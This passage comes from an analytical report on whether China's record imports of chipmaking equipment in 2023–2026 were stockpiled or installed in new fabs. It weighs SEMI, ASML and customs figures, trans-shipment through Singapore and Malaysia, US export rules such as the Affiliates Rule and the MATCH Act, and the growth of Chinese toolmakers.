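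Outsiders can't check most of these figures because the committee keeps the companies' submissions on file, and the committee itself assumes that they are accurate. Applied Materials used an earlier version of the lists and left out affiliates, so its sales to restricted companies are probably understated. In the report's main text, American sales to companies restricted at the time fell by 56 per cent, but in a footnote they grew by 16 per cent. The dollar figures support the main text, so the footnote is probably wrong and may have its two definitions of a restricted company the wrong way round.

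### New fabs or stored tools?

In August 2024, Bloomberg attributed the record imports to fear that the United States and its allies would impose further restrictions. Industry bodies attributed them to investment in new production. SEMI cited a significant rise in Chinese investment, and the Japanese equipment association pointed to spending on general-purpose chips by both established and new Chinese manufacturers, according to ijiwei. TechPowerUp, citing Nikkei, reported that at least ten smaller chipmakers were behind much of the spending. These explanations are compatible, since fear of restrictions can make a company build sooner, but they differ on whether the equipment went into use.

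SEMI's capacity forecasts support the industry's account. In June 2024 SEMI expected Chinese chipmakers' capacity to grow by 15 per cent that year and by 14 per cent in 2025, to 10.1 million wafers a month. That implies an increase of almost 1.2 million wafers a month in 2024, or about two thirds of the growth it expected worldwide. China's share of world spending on equipment was 42 per cent. Mature chips don't need EUV machines, so capacity for them should cost less than capacity for advanced chips. The gap between the two shares is therefore consistent with large-scale construction of mature fabs in China.

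Spending grew faster than these additions to capacity, however. SEMI expected China to add only about 7 per cent more capacity in 2025 than it added in 2024, while equipment purchases rose in 2024 by 17 per cent according to Silverado and 35 per cent according to SEMI's billings data. If tools usually start production the year after delivery, some of the extra purchases may have been early or excessive. They may also have been for fabs due to open after 2025, or for 28-nanometre lines, which need more expensive equipment than older lines. The capacity figures are inconclusive because they are forecasts made when half of the year's tools had yet to arrive.

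In *Dominance by Design*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Silverado's chief executive argues that state support, rather than demand for chips, drives factory construction (Stewart, 2025). Stewart counts more than $50 billion of investment from the first two phases of China's national chip fund and another $47 billion planned for the third. Government bodies own more than 80 per cent of the memory maker CXMT and more than 90 per cent of YMTC. Companies with such owners can keep building when a private company would stop, so weak demand for chips in 2024 is not in itself evidence that they were hoarding tools.

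Stewart also cites a forecast that the supply of 22- and 28-nanometre chips will exceed demand by 230 per cent in 2027. Her chart compares increases in capacity and demand, so the figure probably refers to growth rather than total supply. Either way, a country can build far too many fabs without storing any equipment. Stewart has a policy interest in the argument, because Silverado wants the United States to protect American chipmakers from Chinese competition, but the expansion she describes matches SEMI's forecasts.

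Chip prices provide some indirect evidence that the machines were running. In a US Commerce Department survey published in December 2024, suppliers said China's expansion was beginning to push prices down. Among products whose prices could be compared, 72 per cent were cheaper from Chinese contract chipmakers, with a median difference of 10 per cent. China also exported more chips by volume than any other country in 2024, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *2024 Trends in Global Semiconductor Trade* (2025). Subsidies and weak demand can also lower prices, but machines in storage can't add to the supply of chips. This evidence makes it unlikely that most of the imported equipment was idle, although it can't rule out a smaller reserve of machines or spare parts.

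Chinese chipmakers were also buying many more domestic tools. Stewart reports that the revenue of 19 listed Chinese toolmakers rose from $3.2 billion in 2021 to $9.1 billion in 2024. Part of this growth came from customers replacing foreign suppliers, which the controls gave them reason to do. But companies that were only hoarding foreign machines would have had little use for Chinese ones, since export licences did not threaten their supply. Companies fitting out new production lines would likely buy both.

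## 2025 and 2026: purchases after the rules tightened

If Chinese chipmakers had mainly been stockpiling equipment in 2023 and 2024, their purchases should have dropped sharply in 2025. SEMI did expect China's spending on equipment to contract that year, and ASML told investors in October 2024 that China would provide about 20 per cent of its 2025 revenue. China's share for 2024 as a whole was 36 per cent.

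China's purchases of chipmaking equipment changed little in 2025. SEMI (2026) put China's billings for the year at $49.3 billion, 0.5 per cent less than in 2024, while Silverado's total from customs data rose by about 4 per cent, to $51.1 billion. During 2025 ASML raised its estimate of China's share of its revenue to "a bit over 25%", and the actual share was 29.1 per cent, according to Nikkei Asia.

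ASML's total revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, close to the middle of the range it had forecast in October 2024, so its error was almost entirely in China's share. At the forecast share of a fifth, Chinese customers would have spent €6.5 billion, but they spent about €9.5 billion.

### A short dip in early 2025

Purchases fell and then recovered during the year, which the annual total doesn't show. In the table, the annual figures come from SEAJ (2026) and the quarterly figures from SEAJ, except for two quarters of 2025. The second-quarter figure comes from TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Surge 24% in Q2 2025 to $33.07 bn*, and the third-quarter figure is the annual total minus the other three quarters.

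| Quarter | Billings in China | Billings worldwide | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $10.3 billion | $32.1 billion | 32% |
| April to June 2025 | $11.4 billion | $33.1 billion | 34% |
| July to September 2025 | $14.6 billion | $33.7 billion | 43% |
| October to December 2025 | $13.1 billion | $36.3 billion | 36% |
| January to March 2026 | $11.0 billion | $36.6 billion | 30% |

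China's billings averaged $12.4 billion a quarter in 2024. In the first half of 2025, just after the American rules of December 2024, they fell short of that pace by about $3.2 billion in total. This is roughly what one would expect if Chinese firms had brought purchases forward to beat those rules. But even if early buying caused the whole shortfall, the purchases brought forward would equal only about 6 per cent of a year's billings. Purchases were back above the 2024 average by the summer.

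This is fairly strong evidence against a large stockpile that chipmakers bought once and then ran down, but weaker evidence against a reserve that they would keep for as long as they feared new controls. In 2025, a worldwide shortage of memory chips and the growth of China's AI industry also gave chipmakers new reasons to expand, which could have offset a fall in equipment purchases.

HardverFokusz (2026), a Hungarian technology site, cites an estimate that Chinese firms have stockpiled more than 300 DUV lithography machines, but gives no source. Three hundred unused machines would be more than ASML sold to China in 2024. The figure more likely counts machines that Chinese firms have bought, many of which must be in use.

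### A smaller share of a larger market

China's share of world billings for chipmaking equipment fell from 42 per cent in 2024 to 37 per cent in 2025, almost entirely because other countries bought more. World billings grew from $117.1 billion to $135.1 billion, while China's fell by about $0.2 billion. Taiwan's rose by 90 per cent to $31.5 billion, an increase of about $15 billion, and South Korea's rose by 26 per cent to $25.8 billion. SEMI attributes Taiwan's growth to AI and high-performance computing, and South Korea's to memory, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI processors use. Falls in Europe and North America offset part of these increases.

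ASML's sales followed a similar pattern, and the gap between its sales in China and elsewhere widened in 2026. The company had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). It now expects €44 billion to €45 billion for the full year (AiSeek, 2026, *ASML’s third-quarter sales hit a record €11.7 billion, up 55%*). About 20 per cent of that will come from China, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

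| ASML's revenue, with servicing | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | €28.3 billion | €32.7 billion | €44–45 billion |
| China's share | 36% | 29% | About 20% |
| Sales to China | €10.2 billion | €9.5 billion | About €9 billion |
| Sales elsewhere | €18.1 billion | €23.2 billion | About €36 billion |

ASML's forecast of a 20 per cent share has therefore come true a year late and for a different reason. Its sales to China have fallen a little since 2024, while its sales elsewhere have nearly doubled. If sales to other customers had stayed at their 2025 level, sales of €9 billion to China would still have been about 28 per cent of the total in 2026. The forecast share is also a round number, and if the actual share were 22 per cent, sales to China would be slightly higher than in 2025.

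These figures only partly support the toolmakers' backlog explanation. China's share did fall when other customers returned, but ASML's sales to China have slipped by only about a tenth in two years and remain around €9 billion. A backlog from 2021 and 2022 can't explain sales that high, so most of the machines now arriving must come from newer orders.

Limited supply may be holding down Chinese purchases. In 2023, weak demand elsewhere freed ASML's capacity for Chinese customers. By October 2026 the company was warning that it could not keep up with demand from AI, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). It planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028. Much of this demand is for EUV machines, so its effect on DUV deliveries to China is uncertain.

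In the first quarter of 2026, China's billings were 7 per cent higher than a year earlier, while Taiwan's were up 24 per cent and South Korea's 16 per cent. World billings then grew faster, reaching $40.5 billion in the second quarter and $48.8 billion in the third, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). Even if China's third-quarter billings had stayed at the previous year's high level, its share of the world total would have fallen from 43 to 30 per cent. In July 2026, SEMI forecast that China would remain the largest market until at least 2028 but its growth would slow in 2026.

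### American tools from Singapore and Malaysia

The three large American toolmakers earned about $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, slightly less than the roughly $20 billion that the House committee's figures imply for fiscal 2024. China accounted for more than 30 per cent of each company's sales. Chinese customs data on direct shipments from the United States capture only a small part of this business. Those shipments fell by more than 34 per cent in 2025, to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017.

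China now imports much of its American equipment from Southeast Asia. Nikkei Asia found that shipments from Singapore rose by more than 17 per cent in 2025, to $5.7 billion, and shipments from Malaysia more than doubled, to $3.4 billion. The combined increase was about $2.5 billion, more than twice the fall in direct shipments from the United States. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei that American toolmakers had expanded there to serve customers outside the United States. Lam is building large factories in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore.

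Shipments from the three countries total about $11 billion, compared with the companies' $19 billion. Servicing, tools shipped from other countries and the narrow coverage of Nikkei's figures probably explain most of the difference. The true gap may be larger, because some of the equipment from Singapore and Malaysia was made by other manufacturers, including the Dutch companies ASM and Besi.

Tools made in Malaysia can still fall under American controls, because the December 2024 rules on foreign-made equipment do not exempt that country. The new route mainly makes the customs data misleading. Direct shipments from the United States fell by a third, while the three companies' sales to China fell by less than a tenth.

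### The Affiliates Rule and the MATCH Act

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department's new Affiliates Rule extended the licence requirements for organisations on the Entity List to any company at least half owned by one or more of them. Until then, a listing generally applied only to the organisation it named, so a chipmaker could keep buying through a legally separate subsidiary. Applied Materials warned that the wider controls would cost it $600 million of revenue in 2026, about 2 per cent of the company's total revenue, TelecomLead reported.

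The rule was in force for six weeks. After a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the Commerce Department suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended some of its new export controls on rare earths. The rule was to return on 10 November 2026 unless the department acted again.

Billings in July to September 2025 were the highest of the year, but the Affiliates Rule is unlikely to be the main reason. It came out one day before the quarter ended and took effect immediately, so only buyers who had guessed it was coming could have acted on it. The suspension, by contrast, gave subsidiaries of listed companies a year to buy before a known deadline, much as ASML's customers had in 2023. The 7 per cent rise in the first quarter of 2026 shows no rush, but buyers trying to beat a November deadline would probably have taken most deliveries later in the year.

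Congress is considering much broader controls. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allied governments to align their controls with American ones. The bill covers components and older but still important generations of machines, and it singles out shipments to SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC.

The bill covers components in order to target Chinese toolmakers as well as fabs. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List can't get American parts but can replace many of them with European and Japanese ones. If allies don't adopt the same controls, he argued, American suppliers lose sales while Chinese companies carry on. This is the main argument for a multilateral rule, and it is why the bill depends so heavily on how the Netherlands and Japan respond.

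In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) lists the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act among the subjects of the dispute. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

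The MATCH Act is probably one of those three, but reports of Scott's decision focus on AI chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes the bills as restrictions on sales of advanced chips and does not mention equipment. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December, although it has passed one every year for more than 50 years.

ASML, which would lose sales under the MATCH Act, opposes the bill. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology. His argument is plausible for etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are already becoming more competitive.

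### Advanced chips and memory

In 2023 and 2024 most visible fab construction was for mature chips, but newer plans include many more fabs for advanced chips. SMIC, Hua Hong and chipmakers linked to Huawei aim to expand production at the 7-nanometre and even 5-nanometre level to supply Chinese designers of AI chips, according to Nikkei Asia. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have begun their largest expansions yet in response to the memory shortage.

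CXMT also has more money to spend. It listed its shares in July 2026 and by November was among the world's ten most valuable chip companies, according to TMTPost's *全球半导体TOP10，Q3纷争开始*. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese fab construction would support demand for equipment in 2027 and beyond.

Advanced production without EUV needs a lot of equipment because an immersion machine can't print the finest patterns in one exposure. The fab splits a pattern into parts and repeats the exposure and etching steps for each, which takes more machine time per wafer and adds chances for defects. For the same number of wafers, a fab making 7-nanometre chips this way needs more immersion machines than one making 28-nanometre chips. The 90 or so immersion machines that Chinese firms bought in 2024 would therefore support much less advanced capacity than mature capacity.

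Estimates of how many AI chips China makes vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, well above Kessler's maximum estimate for all Ascend chips.

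Neither figure directly measures what the imported tools can do. Some of Huawei's chips used silicon that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made for intermediaries, so Huawei could sell more processors than SMIC's production lines could supply. Both figures also predate much of the expansion now under way.

The supply of memory also limits China's output of AI processors, which need stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024, leaving Chinese AI chipmakers to rely on HBM bought earlier and whatever domestic suppliers, chiefly CXMT, could make. More logic capacity at SMIC won't produce many more finished AI processors unless the supply of HBM grows too. CXMT's equipment purchases may therefore matter as much to China's AI industry as SMIC's.

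American policy on AI chips could also increase demand for Chinese fabs. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell processors to China for at least 18 months. If it passes, Chinese AI companies will have to buy more domestic chips or make do with less computing power, and Chinese chipmakers will have a stronger reason to buy tools while they can.

### Chinese toolmakers

Foreign purchases account for a shrinking share of the equipment Chinese fabs install. Domestic tools made up about 35 per cent of the equipment installed in China in 2025, up from about 25 per cent in 2024 (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Because foreign purchases were roughly flat, this increase means that fabs added more equipment in total in 2025 than in 2024.

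The 35 per cent probably isn't a share of spending. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world market in 2025 at 12.6 per cent for polishing, 10.2 per cent for etching and cleaning, and 9.8 per cent for deposition. If China buys about 37 per cent of each type of tool and Chinese toolmakers sell almost everything at home, they have about 34 per cent of the Chinese market for polishing and 27 or 28 per cent for the other two.

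Chinese toolmakers held 0.2 per cent of the world lithography market, or about half a per cent of China's own market on the same assumptions. Lithography accounted for about a third of China's imports of integrated-circuit equipment in 2023, so an overall share of 35 per cent by value would require far higher shares of the market for other equipment. Wang's figure is more likely based on the number of machines, which would give a higher share than value because Chinese machines tend to be cheaper.

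The toolmakers' accounts show fast growth that has recently slowed. Naura's revenue rose from 6.1 billion yuan in 2020 to 31.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only 1.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026). Its gross margin also fell, partly because it gave large customers discounts to win market share. Shi sees signs that Chinese toolmakers are undercutting each other in a "race to the bottom".

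Demand still appears strong, judging by toolmakers' order books. ACM's Shanghai company had 17.1 billion yuan of unfilled orders in late September 2026, 88 per cent more than a year earlier. AMEC had more than 18 billion yuan and was scheduling deliveries into the first half of 2027. These orders will take time to appear in revenue, because a Chinese toolmaker typically records a sale only after the customer has installed and tested the machine, which can take from 3 to 24 months. Orders on this scale make more sense if chipmakers are equipping new production lines than if they are merely hoarding foreign tools.

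One industry executive told Nikkei that Chinese chipmakers were buying imported tools "aggressively" because the tools often perform better, and were taking consumable parts from one machine to repair others. If that practice is common, reserves of spare parts can't be plentiful everywhere.

Lithography remains the part of the production line Chinese suppliers are furthest from replacing. Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). His remark fits Dassen's warning about the MATCH Act, since Chinese fabs have less reason to work with an unproven domestic machine while ASML can still sell them a reliable one. But motivation alone would not quickly produce a competitive machine, and the Chinese government's 2025 target date for a domestic immersion DUV machine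 has already passed.
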